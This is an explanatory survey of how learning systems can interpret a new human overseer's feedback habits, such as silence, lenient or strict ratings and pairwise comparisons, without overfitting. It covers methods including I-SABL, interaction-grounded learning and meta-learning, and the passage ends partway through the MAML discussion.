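# Learning a New Overseer's Feedback Conventions Quickly Without Overfitting to Them

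## What a feedback convention is and why a new overseer is hard to learn from

People teach AI systems partly by reacting to what the systems do. A person reads an answer or watches a robot, then gives a score, picks the better of two attempts, or offers praise or a complaint, and a training procedure adjusts the system so that it earns more approval later. This person is the system's overseer (researchers also write trainer, teacher, rater, annotator or user). A feedback convention is the regular way an overseer turns a judgement into a signal. One overseer praises often, another speaks only when something is wrong, and a third never gives a score above 70. A system that gets a new overseer has to learn the new convention from a handful of signals, without also learning that person's slips and quirks.

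An assistant that summarises contracts for a law firm might get a new supervisor who writes "excellent" under one of its first ten summaries for her, "good" under another, and nothing under the other eight. She may have found all ten acceptable and saved her praise for work that stands out, in which case the assistant should carry on as before. She may instead praise whatever is right and pass over whatever is wrong, in which case eight summaries failed and the assistant should change most of what it does. Or she may have been busy and opened only two of the files, in which case her silence on the other eight is not evidence of their quality. Human users most often give an assistant no explicit feedback, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025).

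*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) names two of these habits. A reward-focused trainer typically rewards correct actions and does not respond to incorrect ones, while a punishment-focused trainer typically punishes incorrect actions and does not respond to correct ones. Suppose that half of a system's actions are correct, and that a reward-focused trainer stays silent after 10% of the correct ones and 90% of the incorrect ones. Then only 10% of the actions met with silence are correct. For a punishment-focused trainer with the two rates swapped, 90% are correct. Building in the wrong convention is therefore worse than ignoring silence, because the system will treat silence as evidence of an error when it suggests the action was correct, or the reverse. Inattention needs separate treatment, so the statistical model in *Users as Annotators*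 (2025) includes a quantity for how attentive each user is.

Designers can also set rules for interpreting ambiguous feedback. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model reads each user's reaction and first decides whether it is a clear verdict. Silence, hedging and moving on without comment don't count. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the interpretation depends on what the user does next. "Okay" is positive if the user goes straight on to use the result, and neutral if it stands alone or a new task follows. Designers could instead tell overseers how their silence will be interpreted, but Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that this can change what the silence means. Fixed rules are prudent, but they can discard useful evidence. If silence is never counted, the assistant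 at the law firm learns nothing from eight of its ten tasks, even if the supervisor's silence follows a perfectly regular pattern.

### Target, convention and mistake

Every signal mixes the overseer's target, her convention and her mistakes. The target is what she wants the system to do, which in the example might be to write a one-page summary that puts the termination clause first. The convention is how she signals whether she got what she wanted. A mistake is a signal that misstates her own target. Mistakes can be random, as when she praises a summary with a wrong date because she happened not to check the date, or systematic, as when she wants accuracy above all but consistently praises confident prose more.

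The system should learn the target, use the convention to interpret the signals, and discard the mistakes. But the overseer does not label her signals, and quite different mixtures of the three can produce the same record.

The model that Loftin and colleagues use makes this easy to see, because it splits feedback into two steps. The trainer first judges whether an action fits the target, and gets this wrong with some small probability. She then decides whether to voice the judgement or keep quiet. Let the supervisor misjudge one summary in ten. If all ten summaries are right and she voices her approval of a fifth of the work she considers right, the expected number of praises is 10 × 0.9 × 0.2, or 1.8. Now suppose instead that only two summaries are right, that she voices nine tenths of her approvals, and that she never criticises. The two good summaries yield 1.62 expected praises, the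 eight bad ones another 0.72 through misjudgement, and the total is 2.34. Two words of praise are about what one would expect in either case, although the assistant is doing perfect work in the first and mostly failing in the second. (Whether more data of the same kind would ever tell such cases apart is a formal problem in its own right.)

### The main ways in which conventions vary

Silence is only one of the dimensions along which overseers differ. The main ones are these:

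- Use of silence: no comment can stand for approval, for disapproval, or for nothing at all.
- Position on a rating scale: a lenient overseer's scores sit high and a strict one's sit low, for the same work.
- Spread on a rating scale: some overseers bunch their scores together, while others go to the extremes.
- Point of comparison: an overseer may judge against a fixed standard or against the learner's own recent level.
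- Delay: the signal may follow the action at once or arrive after the system has moved on to something else.

Rating scales have received the most mathematical study. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) gives the example of two reviewers, one who always scores between 0.6 and 1 and another who always scores between 0 and 0.4. The first reviewer's lowest score is therefore higher than the second's highest. Differences in spread are harder to correct. In another of the paper's examples, one reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to the other's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the other's 0.9, so adding a constant to one reviewer's scores would not make them match the other's.

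The simplest correction does add or subtract a single number. It belongs to Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, which Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply to ratings of hate speech. For any two neighbouring points on the scale, the model gives the odds that a rater chooses the higher one:

log odds = θ − δ − α − τ

Here θ is how strongly the comment has the property in question, δ is how demanding the survey question is, α is the severity of the rater, and τ is the threshold for that step of the scale. Take a comment with θ = 1, and set δ and τ to zero. A lenient rater with α = −1 has log odds of 2 and picks the higher point 88% of the time. A strict rater with α = 1 has log odds of 0 and picks it half the time. The comment is the same, so in the model the difference comes from the rater. This partly separates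 convention from target, but only if the raters are judging the same thing, because the model has a single θ for each comment.

The same action can earn praise at one time and a complaint at another because the point of comparison changes. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes such feedback using the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of what the learner would ordinarily do. If the assistant's summaries are usually worth 40 points to the supervisor, one worth 60 has an advantage of +20 and earns praise. Once the usual level is 80, the same summary has an advantage of −20 and earns a complaint. When the assistant reliably does the best thing available, the advantage of doing it again falls to zero and the praise stops. *Human AI interaction loop training* (2020) attributes a similar decline to limited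 patience, with teachers mostly ceasing to send positive feedback while the system acts correctly. On either explanation, silence from such an overseer can mean little in the first week but signal approval by the fourth.

Delayed feedback is mostly a problem for fast systems. MacGlashan and colleagues cite human reaction times of roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, and in that time a robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds makes 6 to 24 more. Unless the robot corrects for the lag, it credits the praise to the wrong decision.

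### Learning a reward from comparisons

Developers of language models commonly ask overseers to compare answers rather than score them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual form of this method. An overseer sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score, or reward. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

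The step from choices to scores needs an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that an overseer prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that the overseer picks A. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 95% when the difference is 3. Training uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If an overseer chose A over B in 90 of 100 comparisons, the estimated difference is about 2.2.

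The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and comparisons can never reveal the absolute level. Asking for comparisons therefore removes the effect of leniency and strictness, because a severe overseer and a mild one who rank two answers the same way make the same choice. Other differences between people remain. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the reward difference by a number specific to each annotator, which is large for someone whose choices follow the rewards closely and small for someone careless. This partly accounts for random mistakes, but it still assumes that everyone has the same underlying rewards.

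Most reward models are pooled, meaning that a single model is fitted to everyone's feedback without regard to who gave it. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest way for this to fail. One user prefers a formal answer to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the model ends up with nearly equal rewards for both answers. If each user makes 100 comparisons and follows their own taste in 90, the formal answer wins 90 + 10 of the 200 comparisons, exactly half. The fitted reward difference is then zero, so the model gives each user a 50% chance of choosing the formal answer, although each user's choices are 90% predictable.

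If the users supply unequal numbers of comparisons, the result changes but is still wrong. Suppose the first user supplies 400 comparisons and the second still supplies 100. The formal answer then wins 74% of the time, which understates the first user's preference and reverses the second user's. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same two outcomes, an inaccurate average or a drift towards the majority.

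Opposite conventions cancel in the same way. An action is correct 10% of the time when the reward-focused trainer stays silent and 90% of the time when the punishment-focused trainer does. Pooling the two gives 50%, so silence looks uninformative even though it is highly informative from each trainer.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens pooling different people's feedback to assuming a single user who holds the average preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the overseer's identity as an example of hidden context, meaning information that affects the feedback but is missing from the model's inputs. The paper proves that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which orders them by how often, on average, they win against the alternatives. Each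 choice counts once, however much it matters to the person choosing. In the paper's illustration, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income applicants, and the assistant learns to leave the grant out.

The obvious remedy is a rater-specific reward model, in which some parameters or inputs differ between overseers. But setting them requires feedback from each overseer, and a new overseer has given hardly any.

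### Cold start and the two errors

A cold start is the period in which a system has little or no feedback from a new overseer. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* with two people who ask how to treat lower back pain. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail and the other is a patient who wants plain instructions, but neither says so. They add that the problem returns with familiar users whenever a task depends on preferences that earlier conversations didn't cover. The cold start also doesn't always pass quickly. Lee and colleagues note that users in PRISM, a widely used dataset of human feedback on language models, have an average of 5.7 conversations each.

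During a cold start, the system can make two errors. It can assume that the new overseer is like the others, which fails everyone who differs from the average. It can also overfit to the overseer by inferring too much from a few signals. Overfitting here means learning chance features, habits or mistakes in one person's feedback that do not predict what that person would want in new cases.

With enough features to choose from, some are likely to match the supervisor's praise by chance. We could describe each of the ten contract summaries by a thousand yes-or-no features unrelated to quality, such as whether the client's name begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. If each feature has a 50% chance of being present in each summary, independently of the other summaries, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being present in the two praised summaries and none of the other eight. On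 average, about one of the thousand features will fit the praise perfectly, but it won't help predict whether the supervisor will praise the eleventh summary.

The two errors trade off against each other, as a second calculation shows. Suppose that overseers score work of the same quality at 70 on average, and that individual overseers' own averages typically lie 10 points above or below that. A single score typically lands 20 points from the overseer's own average, because of mood, slips and differences between tasks. A system that ignores the new overseer's scores and assumes 70 will typically be off by 10 points, however many scores it receives. A system that averages only the overseer's own scores will typically be off by 20 points after one score, 10 after four and 5 after sixteen. The overseer's own scores are therefore the better guide only once there are more than four of them. That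 break-even point would fall to one score if overseers differed from one another twice as much, and rise to sixteen if they differed half as much.

How fast a system should adapt to a new overseer depends on how much overseers differ and how erratic each one is, and the system has to estimate both. Correcting for people's habits based on little evidence can do harm. Wang and Shah recount that John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried adjusting paper scores for each reviewer's habits and generally found the adjustment "significantly harmful". Part of the difficulty, they say, is that each reviewer gives only a few scores and that reviewers' habits are more complicated than the usual corrections allow for.

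Researchers have taken four broad approaches to handling a new overseer's convention. The first is to infer the convention along with the task, so that the meaning of a silence or a score of 60 becomes clearer as evidence about both builds up. The second is to learn from many earlier overseers how to adapt, so that the system can learn more from a few signals from the next one. The third is to treat the overseer as an unfamiliar teammate, whose ways the system must work out while they are already cooperating, with nothing agreed beforehand. The fourth and most cautious is to assume the overseer is close to average and to depart from that assumption only as far as that person's own data justify.

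## First view: work out what the signals mean while learning the task

Any system that learns from feedback assumes something about what the feedback means, even if its designers never wrote the assumption down. For example, a program that counts praise as +1 and complaints as −1, and ignores everything else, treats silence as meaningless for every overseer. On the first view, designers should turn that assumption into an explicit model, with parameters that the system fits to each overseer while it learns the task.

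This should work quickly, mainly because a convention is usually much simpler than a target. The supervisor at the law firm may have opinions on hundreds of details of a contract summary, but two numbers can describe how often she stays silent about good work and about bad work. Every summary she reads is evidence about those two numbers. What the assistant learns about her silence on easy contracts carries over to hard ones, and to the next kind of task she sets. An explicit model also accounts separately for mistakes in the feedback, so one stray complaint makes the assistant a little less confident instead of overturning what it has learned.

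### A model of praise, complaint and silence

The two-step model that Loftin and colleagues use has three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent about an action she judges correct with probability μ+, and about one she judges incorrect with probability μ−. When she does respond, she praises what she judges correct and complains about what she judges incorrect. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives the chance of each signal:

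| Signal | After a correct action | After an incorrect action |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Complaint | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

Take the silence rates used earlier for the two habits (μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9 for the reward-focused trainer, the reverse for the punishment-focused one), and let each trainer misjudge one action in ten. The formulas then give these probabilities:

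| Signal | Reward-focused, correct action | Reward-focused, incorrect action | Punishment-focused, correct action | Punishment-focused, incorrect action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Complaint | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Silence | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Silence still favours "correct" for one trainer and "incorrect" for the other, but the trainers' mistakes reduce the odds from 9 to 1 to about 4.6 to 1. With either trainer, praise favours "correct" and a complaint favours "incorrect", both by 9 to 1. Because praise and complaints mean the same thing from both trainers, the system can use them to work out what each trainer's silence means.

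Explicit signals are also direct evidence about the trainer's habit. Praise is nine times as likely from the reward-focused trainer as from the punishment-focused one, whether the action was correct (0.81 against 0.09) or not (0.09 against 0.01). If the system initially gave the two habits equal probability, a single instance of praise would raise the probability of the reward-focused trainer to 90%.

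The supervisor's praise for two of ten summaries favours the reward-focused habit over the punishment-focused one by 81 to 1. But she might instead voice a fifth of her approvals and never complain (μ+ = 0.8, μ− = 1). Silence would then follow 82% of correct summaries and 98% of incorrect ones, making it very weak evidence of an error. Her first ten reactions make it unlikely that silence signals approval, but they don't show whether it signals an error or means almost nothing.

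### From the model to a learning algorithm

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) needs someone to supply μ+ and μ− in advance. For every situation, it keeps a probability that each available action is the one the trainer wants, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Observe the situation and take the most probable action.
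3. Record the trainer's praise, complaint or silence.
4. Multiply each action's probability by the chance of that signal if that action were the right one.
5. Rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and continue with the next situation.

Suppose there are four possible actions, SABL tries one, and the trainer says nothing. If she is reward-focused and SABL has the right values for her, the probability it gives to that action being correct falls from 25% to 7%, and it tries something else next time. If it wrongly has the punishment-focused values, the probability rises to 60%. SABL then repeats the action, and if she stays silent again, the probability reaches 87%. A wrong convention can therefore make SABL increasingly confident in an error even though the trainer has never approved anything.

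I-SABL (inferring-SABL) removes the need to supply the habit. It looks for the set of target actions that best explains the whole record when one allows for every possible pair of silence rates. Checking all the sets directly soon becomes impractical, since 12 situations with four actions each already allow nearly 17 million. I-SABL instead uses expectation maximization, a standard method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. After every new signal it runs this loop:

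1. Guess the right action for every situation.
2. Treat the guess as true, and work out how well each pair of silence rates explains the record.
3. Use those rates to decide how much a silence should count for or against an action.
4. Choose the highest-scoring action in every situation, and repeat from step 2 until the choices stop changing.

The score in step 4 is simple. For each action in a given situation, and leaving out a common factor, it is

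score = α × (praises − complaints) + β × silences

where α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) and β is an average of

ln( [(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−] )

The average gives more weight to the silence rates that explain the record better. At an error rate of 0.1, α is about 2.2. If the record clearly indicates the reward-focused trainer in the example, β is about −1.5, so three silences count against an action roughly as much as two complaints. For the punishment-focused trainer, β is about +1.5. β is zero for a trainer who is equally likely to stay silent in both cases, so the system ignores silence.

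### Does it speed up learning?

Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms with volunteers, who trained a cartoon dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The volunteer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Volunteers pressed a button when the training seemed complete. Each session started with an untrained dog and used a different algorithm.

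Of the 126 people in the first study, 71 finished training at least one dog. SABL reached a fully correct policy, meaning the right response to all 12 positions, in 53% of sessions. Two learners that treated feedback as a numeric reward did so in 17% and 19%. SABL's advantage most plausibly comes from treating praise and complaints as evidence about which action is right, instead of as amounts to average. It can't come from a better reading of silence, because SABL ran with μ+ = μ−, a setting under which it ignores silence. A smaller difference is that SABL counted only the last signal after each action, which let trainers correct a mistake, while the numeric learners added up all the signals.

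The second study tested inferring the habit directly, by comparing I-SABL with the same silence-ignoring version of SABL. Of 43 participants, 26 finished training at least one dog, and I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50% of sessions against 23% for SABL. The two took about equally long to get half or three quarters of the responses right, and I-SABL did better only after that. This is consistent with a system needing explicit feedback in some situations before it can interpret silence in others. The sample was small, though, and the researchers recruited partly through dog-training groups, whose members often train with rewards alone. People who comment on nearly everything would give I-SABL less silence to learn from.

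Simulated trainers show what a wrong assumption costs. In a grid world with 192 possible target behaviours, the average number of steps before each algorithm identified the right one was:

| Simulated trainer | I-SABL | SABL with the right habit | SABL ignoring silence | SABL with the opposite habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 69 | 65 | 153 | failed in most runs |
| Punishment-focused | 76 | 51 | 191 | failed in most runs |

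Each average is uncertain by about 20 steps, so the differences between the first two columns may be due to chance. Inferring the habit was therefore nearly as good as knowing it in advance, and more than twice as fast as ignoring silence. It also saved the trainer effort: I-SABL needed about 15 explicit signals from the punishment-focused trainer, while the version that ignored silence needed 37. For a trainer who responded to almost everything, the two versions took about the same time (44 and 47 steps). The simulation favors the method, because the artificial trainers produced their feedback from the same model that the algorithms use to interpret it.

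### When the system cannot recognise praise

SABL and I-SABL require signals already identified as praise or complaints. That is reasonable for buttons and plain English, but not for a stranger's gestures or electrical activity in the brain. Najar and Chetouani (2020) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* that most systems that take human advice rely on the designer to fix its meaning. The usual alternative is a calibration session, in which the user produces signals whose meaning the experimenter already knows.

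Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, do without either. Their method starts from a finite list of candidate tasks, one of which must be the task the user has in mind, and a list of possible meanings, such as "correct" and "incorrect". It doesn't need to know which signal goes with which meaning, only that the user sticks to the same signals. For every candidate task, the system does the following:

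1. Label each past signal with the meaning it would have if this were the real task.
2. Set one signal aside, and train a classifier to predict the labels of the others.
3. Check how well the classifier predicts the label of the signal set aside, and repeat for every signal.

The real task should give the labels that are easiest to predict, because a wrong task gives similar signals different labels. The system accepts a task once its score is at least nine times that of every other task.

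For example, suppose a robot in a T-shaped corridor knows that the user wants it to reach either the left or the right end of the crossbar. The user says "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, but the robot doesn't know what either word means. It moves up the stem and hears "dog", moves down and hears "cat", moves left along the crossbar and hears "dog", then moves right and hears "cat". If the goal is on the left, "dog" meant correct both times. If the goal is on the right, "dog" meant correct in the stem, where going up is correct for either goal, but incorrect on the crossbar, so the user would have been inconsistent.

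The robot needed to move both along the bar and in the stem. With moves along the bar alone, either goal would have fitted the signals if the meanings of the two words were swapped, while moves in the stem alone would have revealed what the words mean but nothing about the goal. The method therefore chooses actions for which the candidate tasks predict different responses, given the meanings each one implies for past signals. In simulations, this found the first task faster than moving at random, and much faster than heading for whichever goal currently looked most likely, which rarely distinguished between the candidates.

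Grizou and colleagues then replaced the words with recordings of brain activity. Volunteers had earlier watched a device move on a screen and silently judged each move while electrodes recorded a response that differs between right and wrong moves. Reading this response usually takes a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes. In a simulated five-by-five grid with 25 possible goals, the new method identified the first goal correctly in every run, whatever the quality of the recordings. Systems with a fixed calibration of 200 to 400 moves got it right between 23% and 76% of the time. In one run, the new method finished its first task after 85 moves, before a system with fixed calibration would have finished calibrating. Poor signals slowed the new method down. With artificial signals that even a trained classifier could read correctly only 50 to 60% of the time, it reached no confident answer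 within 500 moves.

Live users are a harder test than recordings, since people may change their signals when a machine seems to misunderstand them. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014), in *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, report that four people guided an agent to a target by brain activity without calibration. Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, describes the results of later experiments with eight users as comparable to those of standard calibration. Grizou adds that a second task goes much faster, because once the system has identified the first task, it can label every past signal correctly and train an ordinary classifier.

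This is strong evidence that a system can learn a convention and a task together from consistency alone. However, the method needs a list of possible tasks. That list is short when the tasks are twenty-five squares on a grid, but nobody could list everything the supervisor might want from a contract summary.

Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, avoid the list by giving the robot a second source of information whose meaning is fixed, either a programmed reward, correct/wrong feedback, or both. The teacher also makes gestures, which the robot recognises as instructions without knowing which action each one stands for. Their architecture, TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping), has four parts:

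- The Task Model learns from the rewards or feedback which action is best in each state.
- The Contingency Model records which gesture the teacher has made most often in each state, so that occasional wrong gestures do little harm.
- The Instruction Model learns what each gesture means. When the Task Model raises its preference for an action in some state, the Instruction Model raises the link between that action and the state's gesture by the same amount.
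- The Shaping Component chooses the next action, following whichever of the Task Model and the Instruction Model has the clearer favourite.

If a gesture occurs in twenty states, the robot can thus combine what it has learned in all twenty and use it in any of them where it is still unsure. In simulations with correct/wrong feedback, the robot finished learning a sorting task within 103 steps in 99% of sessions, compared with 503 steps without gestures. In a maze, the figures were 39 and 393. Gestures still helped in the maze when 30% of them were wrong (253 steps), but when 50% were wrong, the robot did far worse than it did without them (1,756 steps).

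How reliably the robot learns what gestures mean depends on the task it learns them from. In one test, the robot learned a maze with several equally good routes from a programmed reward alone, and received gestures in a tenth of the states. Of 1,000 sessions, 219 never finished. Najar and colleagues explain that the robot could settle on one good route while the teacher was pointing along another, and so link the gesture to the wrong action. Adding correct/wrong feedback solved the problem because the teacher could then correct the robot's misreading.

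### Interaction-grounded learning

A line of work that began in 2021 tries to do without both the list of tasks and the fixed reward. Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, consider a system that sees a situation x, takes an action a and receives feedback y, which might be a gesture, a sound or a brain recording. Behind the feedback is a reward r, equal to 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not, which the system never observes. They prove that it can learn to earn the hidden reward under three assumptions:

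- The feedback carries some information about the reward.
- Given the reward, the feedback does not depend on the situation or the action (in symbols, y ⊥ x, a | r).
- Random actions have a low expected reward.

The system learns a policy, which chooses actions, together with a decoder, which turns feedback into an estimated reward. It looks for the pair that makes the decoded reward as large as possible compared with the decoded reward of random actions. By the independence assumption, this difference equals

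(V(policy) − V(random)) × Δ

where V is the true average reward and Δ is the decoder's average output for satisfied users minus its average output for dissatisfied ones.

A decoder that reverses the meaning of the signals makes Δ negative. A policy worse than random makes the first factor negative too, so the product is positive and the system could learn this wrong pair. The third assumption rules out this mistake. If only one of ten possible actions is right, random choice succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder then scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9, while the worst policy with a reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. With only two actions, both pairs score 0.5 and the system cannot distinguish satisfaction from dissatisfaction.

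In the paper's main test, the system saw a handwritten digit and guessed what it was. The feedback was another handwritten digit, a one if the guess was right and a zero if it was wrong, but the system had no information about what ones and zeros meant. It reached 82% accuracy, compared with 86% for a similar learner that saw the true reward. The gap was small, but both learners had 60,000 examples, and no overseer will give that many signals during a cold start.

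Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, extended the method to feedback that also reflects the action. Both versions still require every user to express satisfaction in the same way, which excludes differences between overseers altogether. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, lifted that restriction. They include the user's identity in x, and make these assumptions instead:

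- Given the user and the reward, the feedback does not depend on the action (y ⊥ a | x, r). People may communicate differently, but each person reacts in the same way to everything they like.
- Under a reference policy, such as choosing at random, the neutral reward of zero occurs more than half the time for every user.
- The feedback reveals the reward perfectly, so for a given user no signal can follow both a satisfying and an unsatisfying action.

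The system then tries to guess, from the user and the feedback, which action it had just taken. Feedback can only help with this guess if it reflects how the user felt about the action. Suppose there are ten actions, chosen at random, and a user who likes exactly one of them. Before any feedback, each action has a probability of 10%. A neutral reaction rules out the liked action and leaves the other nine at about 11% each, while the reaction to the liked action raises its probability to 100%. The system infers a non-neutral reward whenever the probability of the action it took more than doubles.

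Strong dislike can be as rare as strong approval, and the doubling rule can't separate the two. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of a dog that shakes only when the neighbour's lawnmower frightens it. A system with two reward levels would treat the shaking as delight and bring back the lawnmower. The personalised method therefore adds a third level for dissatisfaction. This requires the designer to supply some signals that are definitely negative, which reintroduces a little of the fixed meaning the approach was meant to avoid.

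In a simulation, Maghakian and colleagues created 100 users and 100 feedback words. Each word meant one thing to half the users and the opposite to the other half, and the system sorted the users and the words cleanly into their two groups. AIhub also summarises a trial on image recommendations at Microsoft, where the method received as much positive feedback as a reward formula that engineers had tuned by hand for years, and less negative feedback.

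*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) later proved the first performance guarantee for the personalised setting. It also showed that a tiny error in an estimated probability can push it across the doubling rule's threshold and flip the inferred reward, so its version of the rule replaces the threshold with a gradual slope. The resulting method's total shortfall against the best possible policy grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

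Recent work has moved towards conversations. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) handle interactions of several steps in which the user reacts only at the end, as when an assistant asks questions, uses tools and then delivers an answer. They assume the reaction depends on the user, the final state and the reward, but not on the path that led there. The bound rises to T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall takes sixteen times as many rounds. They tested the method on an artificial task and on real booking data. They also describe 2025 work by Xu and colleagues on natural-language feedback, whose guarantee requires a reliable way to verify the signals.

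A language model that understands English can already recognize "this is wrong" as a complaint, but it still has to learn how much a particular person means by "good", or by saying nothing. Small models of habit, such as I-SABL, are designed to infer this, although the published tests of I-SABL use far simpler tasks than writing.

### What a hand-written model leaves out

Three numbers may be too few to describe how people give feedback, and Loftin and colleagues list several things their model leaves out. It ignores how strong a signal is, so the supervisor's "excellent" and "good" would count the same. It also doesn't account for delayed feedback, or for trainers whose habits differ between parts of a task or change over time. One participant gave up to five rewards for each success at first, then began punishing mistakes once the dog "had 'learned'" the task. Silence from this trainer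 was a bad sign early on and a neutral or good sign later, but I-SABL would fit one pair of silence rates to the whole session.

Designers also can't keep adding detail to the model. If it had separate silence rates for five kinds of document, the assistant would have to estimate ten numbers instead of two, each from about a fifth of the signals. After ten reactions, it would have only two per kind of document and would be fitting noise.

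The volunteers in the dog-training studies had all these irregularities, yet I-SABL still did better than a learner that ignored their silence. One reason may be that the model can learn to ignore silence too. If a trainer's silence follows no pattern, the best-fitting values of μ+ and μ− are nearly equal, and silence has almost no effect on the score. The serious failures in the simulations came from assuming the wrong habit in advance. Habits that change are more dangerous for I-SABL, because old silences still count under an interpretation that no longer holds.

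Interaction-grounded learning requires less hand-written detail, but it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that feedback is perfectly revealing, which means the overseer never makes a mistake, whereas Loftin and colleagues include mistakes in their model. It also assumes that a person always reacts to satisfying work in the same way, which excludes anyone who judges the system against its own recent level and so stops praising it as it improves. The method needs far more data than a new overseer can supply. For the first days with a new overseer, a small model that allows for mistakes is better, provided it infers the overseer's feedback habits and can learn that silence means nothing.

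I-SABL could start with better assumptions, however. It initially treats every pair of silence rates as equally likely for a new trainer, even if data from a hundred earlier trainers show that some pairs are common and others very rare. Each new trainer therefore has to supply evidence that the earlier ones had largely provided.

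## Second view: learn from earlier overseers how to adapt to the next

Suppose a hundred people trained a system before the supervisor at the law firm took over, and 90 of them were reward-focused and ten punishment-focused. With the rates used earlier, her first complaint favours the punishment-focused habit by 9 to 1. A learner that ignores the earlier trainers and starts from equal probabilities will then be 90% sure she has that habit and read her silence as approval. A learner that starts from the earlier trainers' proportions will go from 10% to 50% and remain undecided. If she complains a second time, it will reach 90% too.

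The second view extends this idea from a single habit to all the ways overseers differ. A system that has met many overseers can learn which differences recur, and then it only has to use a new person's few signals to work out how that person differs in those ways. This should also reduce overfitting. In the example with ten contract summaries, about one of a thousand irrelevant features matched the supervisor's praise by chance, on average. If earlier supervisors had shown that only ten features influence anyone's praise, the risk of a chance match among those ten would be about 1%.

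Meta-learning trains a system on many small learning problems so that it can learn a new one from few examples. Here each earlier overseer is one problem, and nobody has to specify in advance how people differ. But most published systems learn from comparisons and predict which of two answers a person will choose. Comparisons don't include silence or scores that could be lenient or strict, so the results are mostly about how fast a system can learn what a new person wants.

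### The inner and outer loops

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method that most of this work uses, known as MAML. It suits any model that learns by gradient descent, which means changing the model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces its errors. MAML looks for starting parameters from which a few such steps are enough. With overseers as the learning problems, it works like this:

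1. Split each earlier overseer's feedback into a support set and a query set.
2. Inner loop: start from the shared parameters θ and take one or a few steps on one overseer's support set, which gives adapted parameters θᵢ = θ − α∇L(θ, supportᵢ).
3. Measure the errors that θᵢ makes on the same overseer's query set.
4. Outer loop: after doing this for several overseers, change the starting point to reduce their total query error, θ ← θ − β∇ΣL(θᵢ, queryᵢ).
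5. Repeat with other overseers.

L is the error, ∇ is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α and β are the step sizes. For a new overseer, the system runs only the inner loop.

The outer loop judges a starting point by the errors that remain after adaptation. Suppose the system has a single adjustable number. For half of the overseers the best value is 0, and their feedback is so clear that one inner step reaches it from any starting point. For the other half the best value is 10, but their feedback is weak and one step covers only a tenth of the distance. If the system starts at the midpoint, 5, it ends up exactly right for the first group and at 5.5 for the second. If it starts at 10, it ends up right for both. MAML would therefore start at 10, although that is a poor guess for half of the overseers before they give any feedback.

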